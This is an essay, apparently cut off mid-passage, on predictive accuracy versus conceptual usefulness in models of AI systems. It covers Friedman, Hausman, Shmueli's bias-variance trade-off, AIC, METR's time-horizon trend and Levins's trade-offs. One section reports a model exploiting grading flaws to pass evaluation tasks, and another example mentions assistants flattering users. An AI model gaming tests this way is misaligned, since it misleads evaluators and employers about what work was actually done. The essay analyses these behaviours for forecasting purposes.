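# Predictive accuracy and conceptual usefulness in choosing models of AI systems

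## What a model of an AI system is

A model is a simplified stand-in that people use to reason about a real thing, called the model's target. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn about the air resistance of a full-sized one, and epidemiologists simulate an outbreak on a computer. People also use models to reason about artificial intelligence, often without noticing. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot wants to please its users is treating it as an agent with desires, while someone who calls it glorified autocomplete is treating it as a bigger version of the feature on a phone keyboard. These two people will expect different things from the same software.

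The choice of model therefore matters. Two obvious criteria are how well a model predicts what the system will do and how much it helps people think about the system.

### Maps, targets and deliberate errors

Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024), explain modelling through the map of an underground railway. The railway is the target and the map is the model. They insist on including the rider who uses the map to get from one station to another, because nothing is a model until somebody uses it as one. The solar system, for example, existed for billions of years before the physicist Niels Bohr used it as a model of the atom, with electrons in place of planets.

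Abstraction is leaving features of the target out of a model. A metro map, for example, omits the distances between stops and whether a line crosses the river by tunnel or bridge. Idealisation is putting something into a model that one knows to be false of the target. The map shows a straight line where the track bends, and evenly spaced stations where the real ones are two minutes apart in the centre and six in the suburbs.

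The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* makes the same distinction with an example from physics. A classical model of the planets gives each planet's position over time and leaves out everything else about them, which is abstraction. It also treats the planets as ideal spheres, which is idealisation. Some philosophers use the terms less strictly, and still call it abstraction when a modeller neglects a factor that makes a causal difference, even though the model is then false.

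The distinction is worth having because omissions and falsehoods need different checks. With an omission, one asks whether the missing feature bears on the question at hand. With a deliberate falsehood, one can often put the truth back bit by bit and see whether the conclusion holds. A calculation about a skater on frictionless ice is safe to use if adding a little friction changes the answer only a little. (This does not always work: some models fall apart once the modeller removes the false assumption.)

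Many errors in a model do no harm. New York's Broadway line isn't really the color shown on the subway map, but that doesn't mislead riders. If the map showed two nearby but unconnected stations as a single dot, a rider might plan to change trains there and find that she had to leave the system to do it. Which errors matter depends on what the user wants the model for, an idea that philosophers call adequacy for purpose.

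The statistician George Box made a similar point in the 1976 paper behind the saying that all models are wrong. The software company SAS went back to the paper in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), and the original passage is more demanding than the slogan. Box urged scientists to look for economical descriptions of nature and, since any such description is wrong somewhere, to watch for what is "importantly wrong". His examples came from statistics. Nature has never contained a normal distribution or a straight line, yet a statistician who assumes them can often derive results that are close enough to use. The 1976 paper contains the idea behind the familiar ending, "but some are useful", but not in those words.

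### Forecasts, sketches and metaphors

The phrase "AI model" is another source of confusion. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces how its meaning has shifted with the technology. As late as 2022 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, defined AI models as representations of an AI system's surroundings. Most people now use the phrase for a piece of software, a trained network such as GPT-5. A model *of* a language model, by contrast, is what a person uses to think about that software, and it may be only a comparison in her head.

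Models of AI systems can have little in common. Some are quantitative and use measurements to make forecasts. The simplest is a curve drawn through past test scores and extended to next year. Philosophers of science would call such a curve phenomenological, meaning that it covers only what one can observe and posits no underlying mechanism. Anyone can check the forecast by comparing it with next year's score.

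A mechanism sketch describes a system's parts and how they interact, usually without numbers. Lin (2026) gives one for products such as chat assistants in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The language model at the centre takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. A separate procedure picks one piece, and the process repeats. The other components include instructions from the developer, search tools and storage. When the output is a command to a tool, the surrounding software runs the command and puts the result into the next input. If a user notices that the assistant has her name right a week after she typed it, she can use Lin's sketch to identify three places where the name might be stored: the network's weights, the text currently in its input, and an external store that the product maintains, though she can't use it to work out how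 often the assistant gets names right.

Some models are metaphors or analogies. A metaphor describes one thing in the words of another, and an analogy also draws conclusions from the comparison. Lin's examples include "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG" of the web. Several began as careful arguments of limited scope. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of very large language models, which also covered where their training data came from and what harm their output might do. People later used the phrase on its own as a general account of what such systems are. Lin calls the result a folk theory, and adds that experts hold folk theories as readily as anyone else.

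A metaphor of this sort can be a single verb, which makes it easy to miss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks in describing software in human terms, reports the researcher Mitchell's proposal to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that the system's output contains the answer. It also cautions that no metaphor is a literal or complete description.

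The same idea can fall into more than one of these categories. "Autocomplete" is a metaphor when a columnist uses it to dismiss a chatbot. It is also a fair one-word sketch of the first stage of the network's training, and a researcher could turn it into a quantitative claim about which tasks such a network should fail. Anyone assessing the idea has to find out which version is meant.

### How developers build a language model

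A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers run a huge amount of text through the network. At each point the network outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm compares these with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers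 feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights again so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge and skills, so it is not a separate filter that could be removed.

Few people in the field would dispute that outline, but it doesn't settle what kind of system the developers end up with. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe three competing pictures of a finished assistant: a rigid program that matches inputs to its training data, an alien creature whose thinking nobody can understand, and something like a digital human. They add that the right way to make an assistant useful and safe would differ quite a bit between these pictures.

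### Complete copies and Bonini's paradox

Developers can inspect every weight in an AI system and record every calculation, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this access does little to explain how the system works. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow those lines easily. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

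Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has no such short list. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and each rule they add leaves a great deal still to learn. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network with broad human-like abilities to be harder to compress than one that only plays Go, because most of what it contains comes from the world, and the world is full of unrelated detail. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song, none of which can be derived from a general principle.

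Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas without tracking every molecule, because temperature and pressure summarise what the molecules are doing. Neural networks may have similar summary quantities. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it, because molecules are interchangeable while each unit in a brain may be unique. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) accepts that a satisfying description may not exist for every network, but finds it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a full list of weights and activity. That view seems more likely to be right. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found internal patterns that correspond to traits such as sarcasm, and changed an assistant's behaviour by activating them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of these systems as poorly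 understood.

Studying the short training code instead of the finished weights, as Lillicrap and Kording advised, helps less than it might appear. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats training as a complex dynamical system in which the starting weights and the choice of data both affect learning, so even a researcher who knows the code struggles to predict what changing it will do.

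In management research, Starbuck named this general difficulty Bonini's paradox. As a model becomes more realistic, it also becomes as hard to understand as the thing it represents. *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (Starbuck, 2004) describes how Charles Bonini, a fellow doctoral student, wrote a detailed computer simulation of a business firm, including how it set prices and production. Bonini admitted in his dissertation that he could not fully explain the simulated firm's behavior because the model was too complex to trace. A full set of weights is the extreme case, because it is a perfect copy of the language model and therefore just as hard to understand.

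Anyone who wants to think about an AI system must therefore leave things out, and people differ over what to leave out. Seven models come up often in research and public debate:

- An agent with goals: the system has something like beliefs and desires, and acts sensibly on them.
- An author simulating characters: the language model is the writer, and the assistant is one of the characters.
- Features and circuits: a partial wiring diagram of the network, with a role for each part.
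- A trend curve: past measurements of ability, extended into the future.
- A product of evolution: training shaped the system roughly as natural selection shapes organisms.
- A parrot: the system recombines the wording of its training text without grasping what it means.
- An ordinary technology: AI is a tool like electricity, which spreads as firms and institutions adapt to it.

### Two criteria for choosing

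Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match observations not used to build it. The observations must be separate because a curve can pass through every data point used to fit it and still miss the next one. Conceptual usefulness is how much a model helps people, apart from its forecasts, to understand the target, reason about "what if" cases, and find questions worth asking.

A model can do well on predictive accuracy and badly on conceptual usefulness, or the reverse. A complete copy of an AI system's weights is as accurate as a model can be, since running it on a new input gives the same probabilities as the original, but it explains nothing. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, don't accurately describe any actual population, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yet they gave ecologists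 a starting point for more realistic models. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that when accuracy is the main pressure on a predictive system, we should expect it to predict well but be too complex for anyone to explain to others.

The same thing can happen with an everyday AI product. Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. One analyst checks a sample of its answers each month, consistently finds that about 3 in 100 are wrong, and correctly forecasts the same rate for the next month. Her colleague thinks of the assistant as an author playing a bank clerk. He can't forecast an error rate, but when the marketing department proposes new instructions to make the clerk breezier and more eager to please, he asks whether a character like that would admit to not knowing a fee. The analyst's tally gives her no reason to ask this, and all her data come from the old instructions.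 Her colleague may be wrong about the answer, and the bank would have to test the new instructions to find out.

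## Prediction as the test of a model

The bank analyst used her tally to forecast the assistant's error rate correctly, but the tally did not explain the errors. Many scientists would still prefer it to her colleague's model of the assistant as an author playing a clerk, because her forecasts had come true and he had not yet tested his idea. The best-known argument for judging models by their predictions comes from economics.

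### Friedman's case for prediction alone

In the 1940s economists were arguing about the theory of the firm, which says that a business expands production until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from selling it. Richard Lester and other economists surveyed businessmen about how they made such decisions, and the answers didn't seem to fit the theory.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that such evidence was irrelevant. He argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the things it sets out to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For the theory of the firm, this means predicting what happens in markets.

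Friedman's example was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, an object falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. People also use the formula for objects that fall through air, which has a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch at sea level. Friedman called it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero, because the number by itself is neither large nor small. One has to test the formula by dropping things. It works well for a compact ball that falls from a roof and fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball that falls from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, because the ball stops accelerating well before it lands. Air is thinner at that height, and so closer to a vacuum, so someone who judged the formula by the realism of its assumption would have expected it to work better from the aeroplane than from the roof.

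Friedman's most famous example is an expert billiard player. One can probably predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, measures every angle by eye and solves the equations in an instant. He does none of this, and if asked how he chooses a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. The prediction works anyway because he would not be an expert if his shots weren't close to the ones the equations give. Friedman thought that economists could likewise predict firms well by supposing that firms calculate how to maximise profit.

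He also suggested that leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. This correctly implies that leaves usually grow more densely on the south side of a tree, and nobody has to believe that leaves try to do anything. People reason in the same "as if" way when they predict a chess program's next move by asking what it wants.

Friedman went further and claimed that an important theory must have unrealistic assumptions, because it explains a great deal with very little and so has to ignore almost everything about the situation. This confuses abstraction, which leaves things out, with idealisation, which introduces false assumptions. Omitting the rabbit's foot from a theory of billiards doesn't make the theory false. But the claim that the player solves equations is false, and the need to leave things out doesn't show that this falsehood is harmless.

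In other respects, Friedman's position is milder than its reputation. He treated the range of conditions in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis, so the law of falling bodies is incomplete without a statement of which objects and heights it covers. He also accepted that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations. He wrote that scientists may choose among equally accurate ones by simplicity and fruitfulness, which includes the further research a theory suggests. In his view, conceptual usefulness can therefore help scientists choose between theories that predict equally well, but it can't make up for bad predictions.

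A later collection of studies, also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Readers still disagree about what Friedman meant. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that none of the usual readings fits the whole essay.

### Looking under the hood

One of the best replies to Friedman came from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who reprints it in *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007) as *Why Look Under the Hood?* Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, Friedman's view that a good theory is one that predicts well within its own field, but he denies that checking those predictions is the only way to find out whether a theory is good.

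Suppose that a good used car is one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably. A buyer who takes a test drive still has reason to let a mechanic open the hood, because the drive covers only a few miles of the car's future and the state of the engine is evidence about the rest. If she could somehow test the car's whole future, the mechanic would have nothing to add. The mechanic helps most when the buyer wants to use the car in new conditions or when it has broken down. Similarly, Hausman argues that the assumptions of a theory matter most when people extend it to new circumstances or have to repair it after a failed prediction.

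He concedes that a broken air conditioner doesn't matter in Alaska, and that an economist studying the grain market can safely assume people can buy grain in any quantity, however tiny. He also concedes that a long record of good performance makes inspection less urgent, and that theories don't wear out as engines do. But people often don't know where a theory's limits lie, so a theory can fail as suddenly as an engine, and a test of an economic theory is usually harder to interpret than a test drive.

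Hausman has the better argument here, even for people who care only about predictions. The predictions that matter to them are the ones they haven't yet been able to check, and a theory's assumptions are evidence about those. Someone who understands air resistance can predict that a feather will fall more slowly than a ball before dropping either of them. Friedman held that nobody can use a theory's assumptions to work out where it applies, and that people know the simple formula for falling bodies fails for feathers only because they have seen feathers fall. That is true of someone who knows nothing about air, but Friedman himself mentions a more general theory that accounts for air resistance. He adds that physicists arrived at it largely by trying to explain the simple formula's errors.

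The economist Herbert Simon had raised a different objection in 1963, in a comment that Hausman's anthology also includes. Friedman's defence depended on the theory's predictions about markets being right, and Simon pointed out that nobody had checked them directly. To find out whether firms really charge the prices that maximise their profits, an economist would have to know what those prices are, and she is no better at calculating them than the firms. Simon thought physicists were entitled to assume a vacuum for another reason: real conditions are sometimes close to one, and conclusions that hold exactly in a vacuum then hold approximately. He called unrealistic assumptions a necessary evil. (The ball from the aeroplane shows that "close" has to cover more than air pressure.)

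AI systems are an obvious case for the mechanic, because developers replace them every few months and users keep giving them new kinds of work.

### How statisticians score a forecast

A real ball never takes exactly the time that the formula gives, so a test can only show how accurate a model is and whether another model is more accurate. This requires a score. The most common is squared error, which is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, squared and then averaged over many cases. Squaring keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

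The outcomes used to test a model must not have been used to build it, but they can be in the past. *State of the field*, a review of why novel predictions matter, explains that philosophers now mostly ask whether scientists took the evidence into account when they constructed the theory. If they did, the theory merely accommodates the evidence. Friedman also allowed predictions about past events. For example, a hypothesis may imply that something happened in 1906, and old records can then confirm or contradict it.

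Researchers often don't test their models' predictions on new data. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes a search of 1,072 papers from the two leading journals on information systems. Fifty-two of the papers used data and claimed to predict something, but only seven of those had properly built or tested a model for prediction. A common mistake is to report R², which measures how closely a model fits the data used to build it, as if it measured predictive power. The usual remedy is to build the model on part of the data and score its predictions on the rest.

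Shmueli then uses a standard result that splits the expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the model were correct and its numbers exactly right. Bias is the error that comes from giving the model the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from having only a sample of data, because a different sample would have produced slightly different forecasts.

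Suppose customers with a certain kind of question give the bank's assistant an average of 7.4 points out of ten. Three analysts, each with her own sample of past chats, forecast 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5. Their average forecast is 7.0, so the bias is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. The forecasts lie 0.5, 0 and 0.5 points from that average, so their variance is about 0.17. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.33, which equals the average squared distance between the three forecasts and 7.4. Individual customers also differ from one another, which adds noise that the analysts can't reduce by changing the model.

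A researcher who wants to explain something tries above all to remove bias, because she wants her model to match the real causes. A forecaster wants the smallest total error from bias and variance, and will accept some bias if it reduces the error from variance by more than it adds.

### How a false model can predict better

Because of that trade-off, a model that leaves out a real cause can give better forecasts than a model that includes it. Shmueli proves this for simple equations.

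Suppose that a customer's score depends on how hard her question was and how many minutes she waited, plus noise from unrecorded causes. Each extra minute of waiting lowers the score by 0.2 points. Waiting times have a variance of 1, so they typically differ from the average by about a minute, and customers with hard questions wait no longer than anyone else. The noise has a variance of 4, so it typically shifts scores by about two points.

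One analyst's model includes both causes. A second analyst leaves out waiting time, so his model is false. The resulting bias increases his expected squared error by the squared effect times the variance of waiting times, or 0.2² × 1 = 0.04. The first analyst has to estimate the effect from her data, and the error in that estimate increases her expected squared error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of chats.

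| Chats in the sample | Cost of leaving waiting out | Cost of estimating its effect | Better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 4/50 = 0.08 | False model |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4/100 = 0.04 | Neither |
| 200 | 0.04 | 4/200 = 0.02 | True model |

The false model predicts better with 50 chats and worse with 200, although the causes of customer satisfaction are the same in both rows and only the amount of data differs. The margin at 50 chats is also tiny. Excluding errors that both models share, the totals are 4.04 and 4.08, and nearly all of each total is noise.

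Shmueli says the false model has the advantage when the data are noisy, the missing cause has a weak effect or hardly varies, the sample is small, or the causes are closely correlated. Correlation helps the false model because one cause can stand in for another. If customers with hard questions also waited longer, a model that included only difficulty would capture part of the effect of waiting.

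Better predictions therefore do not show that a model is truer. This is a problem for anyone who uses Friedman's test to discover how the world works, but not for Friedman, who asked only for predictions.

### Choosing a curve with AIC

The analysts could fill in that table only if they already knew the true effect of waiting, in which case they wouldn't need to estimate it. In practice they have to judge from the data which model will predict better. They can set some chats aside, or they can use a formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, the Akaike information criterion:

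AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the analyst has to estimate, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to her data once she has chosen the values of those quantities that fit the data best. The model with the lower AIC is likely to forecast better.

The formula includes the 2k because a model generally fits the data used to estimate it better than it will fit new data. Each extra quantity lets the analyst fit the model a little more closely to her data, including accidents of the sample that won't recur in the next one. Akaike showed that, on average, ln L overstates how well the model will fit new data by about 1 for each quantity estimated, and adding 2k corrects for this.

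Suppose that with 50 chats, the model without waiting has three quantities to estimate (k = 3) and ln L = −106.0. Its AIC is 6 + 212 = 218. Including waiting raises k to 4 and ln L to −105.5, so the AIC becomes 8 + 211 = 219. The fit improves by less than the penalty, so the analyst should leave waiting out. An extra quantity is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 1. In the bank example, the average gain is about 0.75 with 50 chats, 1 with 100 and 1.5 with 200, so AIC breaks even at 100 chats, as in the table. Individual samples vary, however, and AIC would favour the model with waiting in roughly a quarter of samples of 50.

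Forster and Sober brought this result to philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They argued that data bear on what shape of curve to draw, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each shape will predict. Many philosophers had believed that data could never settle the choice, because a sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point, and that a scientist who preferred a smooth curve was relying on a separate principle of simplicity. On Forster and Sober's account, a scientist can prefer simple curves without believing that nature is simple. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a later book chapter, calls this "quite a revelation" to a field that had treated simplicity as an obscure matter of human insight.

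AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source as the old data. This limit matters a great deal for AI because a new chat with the same assistant and similar customers comes from the same source, but a chat with next year's assistant may not.

### When conditions change

Suppose the bank has so much spare capacity that every customer waits exactly one minute for a whole year. A model without waiting times forecasts as well as one with them, so no scoring method can separate the two. Because waiting times never vary, even an analyst who suspects that they matter can't estimate their effect from the data. If demand then rises and customers wait six minutes, every forecast will be a point too high. A colleague who had seen customers lose patience elsewhere might have warned the analyst about this, though more data from the quiet year would not have revealed it.

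This is Hausman's argument in statistical form. A track record can't show the effect of a cause that has never varied, so information about that cause has to come from outside the record.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on tens of millions of planetary orbits that they had simulated with Newton's laws, so they knew the true mechanism. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* reports that the network predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets. The forces were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied changed depending on which part of the data the researchers examined. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training data.

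The Transmitter concludes that nobody could use such a network to send a rocket to the Moon. The article reports no test of this by Vafa's team, and poor answers to a new question don't prove that the network contained nothing like Newton's law. Still, a rocket that fires its engine follows a path unlike any planet's, so a collection of rules about planets gives little reason to trust the network's predictions for a rocket. *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling* (2023) criticises a similar inference in psychology, where researchers treat a network's success at imitating human performance as an explanation of human intelligence.

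Some writers doubt that explanation adds anything that better prediction couldn't supply. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call the output of machine learning "naked prediction", meaning numbers without any account of what exists or how it works. They find most of the usual arguments for interpretable models, such as simplicity and lower risk, indecisive. They argue that an algorithm with enough data would eventually match the predictions of the true theory. They see one possible exception in systems that can switch abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, though they don't regard that argument as final. They value a theory mainly because it satisfies people's wish to know what the world is like.

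The weak point is "enough data", because nobody has data from conditions that haven't occurred yet. A forecaster who wants to know about next year's AI systems has this problem.

### METR's time horizons

Trend curves give forecasts without describing a mechanism, and the best-known one for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR pays experienced professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, called the model's time horizon. A model with a 60-minute horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however fast the model itself works.

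METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Fitting the line means estimating two quantities, its height and its slope, and requires no information about chips, training data or spending.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update with a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the long-run figure combines old and new measurements, and the points now fit a straight line slightly less closely.

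A forecaster choosing between one straight line and a line that bends upwards in 2024 faces a choice similar to the one at the bank. If progress did speed up, the straight line is biased. The bent line has more variance because it has more quantities to estimate and only recent AI models provide data for its steeper part. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, METR had only six data points behind its estimate when it first suggested a speed-up.

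Claude Opus 4.6 provides a rough test. Anthropic released it in February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 3.2 hours, or 3.4 hours using METR's 196 days. If it doubles every 89 days, the horizon should have been about 15 hours. METR reported about 12 hours, so the fast rate came much closer.

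Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's value rather than the fitted line, so they are off if that model lay above or below the line. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 60 minutes and the 12 hours are not fully comparable. Neither problem seems big enough to explain the slow rate's error, which was a factor of almost four.

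A more serious problem is that METR calculated the fast rate in January 2026, from data that included models released during those 346 days, so it wasn't a forecast for most of that period. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon in the January results, 320 minutes, and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. From there, the slow rate gives a horizon of 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6 and the fast rate gives 9.4 hours. Both are too low, and they are too close together for a single measurement to show which rate is more accurate.

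### How far to extend the line

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the fast trend will end in 2026 or 2027, with a return to slower growth, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. (Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and the developers' software rewards success.) The reasoning is probably that developers can make quick gains while they shift money into a new method, but that method's share of the budget can't keep growing forever. The date may be wrong, but the argument is the kind Hausman recommended. The trend line has no term for spending, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have no reason to expect a slowdown.

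Recent experience gives reason for caution in the other direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making her own forecasts, she already thought those for software engineering were much too conservative.

The general pattern doesn't seem to depend on METR's choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to an unrelated set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026. This is weaker evidence than METR's because language models estimated how long people would need, and no one was timed.

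METR's measurements can't settle the dispute for now, because its test is almost too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the tasks as "nearly saturated" and calls for longer ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that new models may not be measured for some time, or at all. At the start of September 2026, the latest measurement was still from June.

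### When a model cheats on the test

That June reading was for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and METR gave three figures for it: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because the model cheated on some tasks and METR scored the cheating in different ways. A model cheats if, for example, it exploits a flaw in the grading program to pass without doing the task. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure because the model didn't do what it was asked, count it as a success because the model got the required result, or leave it out.

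The scoring decision changes which trend looks right. A forecaster who started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and looked four months ahead would expect about 18 hours at the slow rate and about 31 at the fast rate. The 11.3-hour figure is below both forecasts, and the 71-hour figure is above both. Depending on the scoring, progress has either almost stopped or sped up again. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so they are poor evidence for either conclusion.

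The forecaster first has to decide what she is trying to predict, so more data wouldn't remove the difficulty. An employer who wants to know how much work she can hand over to the model should count cheating as failure, since the work doesn't get done. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can do the task might leave out runs in which it cheated, because they don't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

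## What simplified models offer besides prediction

A trend line that correctly forecasts next year's AI systems doesn't show what would happen if developers trained them differently. Scientists often accept worse forecasts from a model that helps them answer such questions. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what modellers gain from this tradeoff.

### Levins's trade-off

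In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) estimated what a complete model would need to describe many species that eat one another, age and evolve in a changing environment. It would have perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of quantities to measure, many of which would each take a lifetime. The computers of the time couldn't solve the equations. Even if they could, Levins thought, the solution would be a mass of symbols that nobody could understand. Bonini had the same problem with his simulated firm.

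Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins named three qualities they would like their models to keep. A general model applies to many systems, a realistic model makes assumptions that match those systems, and a precise model gives definite results instead of "more" or "less". Levins claimed that nobody can maximise all three at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality to measure a particular species closely and forecast its numbers over a short period. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations with exact solutions, hoping the errors would cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so their conclusions were comparisons, for example between species on islands and on continents.

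Models of AI systems differ in much the same way. The bank analyst's monthly tally is precise and close to the facts, but it covers only one assistant. METR's trend line covers many systems and gives numbers, while ignoring nearly everything about how they work. The claim that an assistant will tend to flatter users if its developers reward it for pleasing them applies widely and may describe training correctly, but it gives no estimate of how often the flattery will occur.

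Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the trade-off isn't necessary. As *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* explains, they argued that a modeller can't always change one of the three qualities without changing the others. Suppose a biologist adds a term for overcrowding to an equation for population growth. The new equation is more realistic because it includes another real cause. It is also more general because it covers crowded populations as well as uncrowded ones, for which the term is zero. Once she fills in the numbers, its forecasts are as definite as before.

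Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had said nobody can maximise all three qualities at once, and that this still allows a modeller to improve all three if she starts with a poor model. Such improvements become harder to find as the model gets better, until any further gain in one quality reduces another. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always helped.

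He also denied that extra detail always makes a model more realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is a realistic assumption. If a modeller replaces it with separate terms for zinc and magnesium, her model becomes more detailed but less realistic, because it now implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

Levins's picture of improvements running out illustrates his claim but doesn't prove it. Later work supplied some of the missing argument. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg defended Levins and read the 1966 article as mainly a case for using several idealised models side by side. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The structure of tradeoffs in model building*, showed that some relationships between precision and generality are trade-offs. For example, the statement that an assistant gets between 2% and 4% of answers wrong is more precise than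 the statement that it gets between 1% and 10% wrong, so it is true of fewer assistants.

Other trade-offs come from the modeller's circumstances. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* defends Levins on the ground that he was writing about how people with limited abilities build models in practice. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, complains that philosophers have neglected practical trade-offs, and finds that the best way to handle the one he studies depends heavily on context. This weaker version of Levins's claim is enough for choosing between models of AI, because people have limited time and attention whether or not a perfect model is possible in principle.

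### Three reasons to include a falsehood

Weisberg also sorted idealisations by the modeller's reason for making them, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007).

In Galilean idealisation, the modeller distorts the target because she couldn't otherwise do the calculation. She intends to remove the distortion when she has better mathematics or a faster computer. A researcher is in this position if she studies a small language model as a stand-in for a large one because her equipment can't handle the large one.

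In minimalist idealisation, the modeller includes only the main causes of the behaviour she wants to explain. She doesn't plan to add the rest later, because more detail would make those causes harder to see.

The third kind, multiple-models idealisation, is Levins's strategy. The modeller builds several models that contradict one another and have different strengths, and doesn't expect to ever merge them into one. Walmsley (2020), in *The strategy of model building in climate science*, applies Levins's advice to climate research, where simple models can complement the very detailed simulations.

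The modeller's reason for simplifying determines whether "that's unrealistic" is a fair complaint. It is fair against a Galilean idealisation that the modeller could by now have removed. But a critic of a minimalist model has to show that it leaves out one of the main causes.

### The Volterra principle

The most studied example of a model that is poor at forecasting and good at explaining concerns fish. During the First World War there was much less fishing in the Adriatic, and the fishery statistics showed that predatory fish had become more common relative to their prey. When fishing recovered after the war, the ratio shifted back. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) recounts how the mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka also proposed:

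x' = ax − bxy

y' = −cy + dxy

Here x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and x' and y' are the rates at which those numbers change. The prey multiply at rate a when there are no predators, and the predators die off at rate c when there are no prey. The xy terms represent meetings between the two, which reduce the prey at a rate set by b and increase the predators at a rate set by d.

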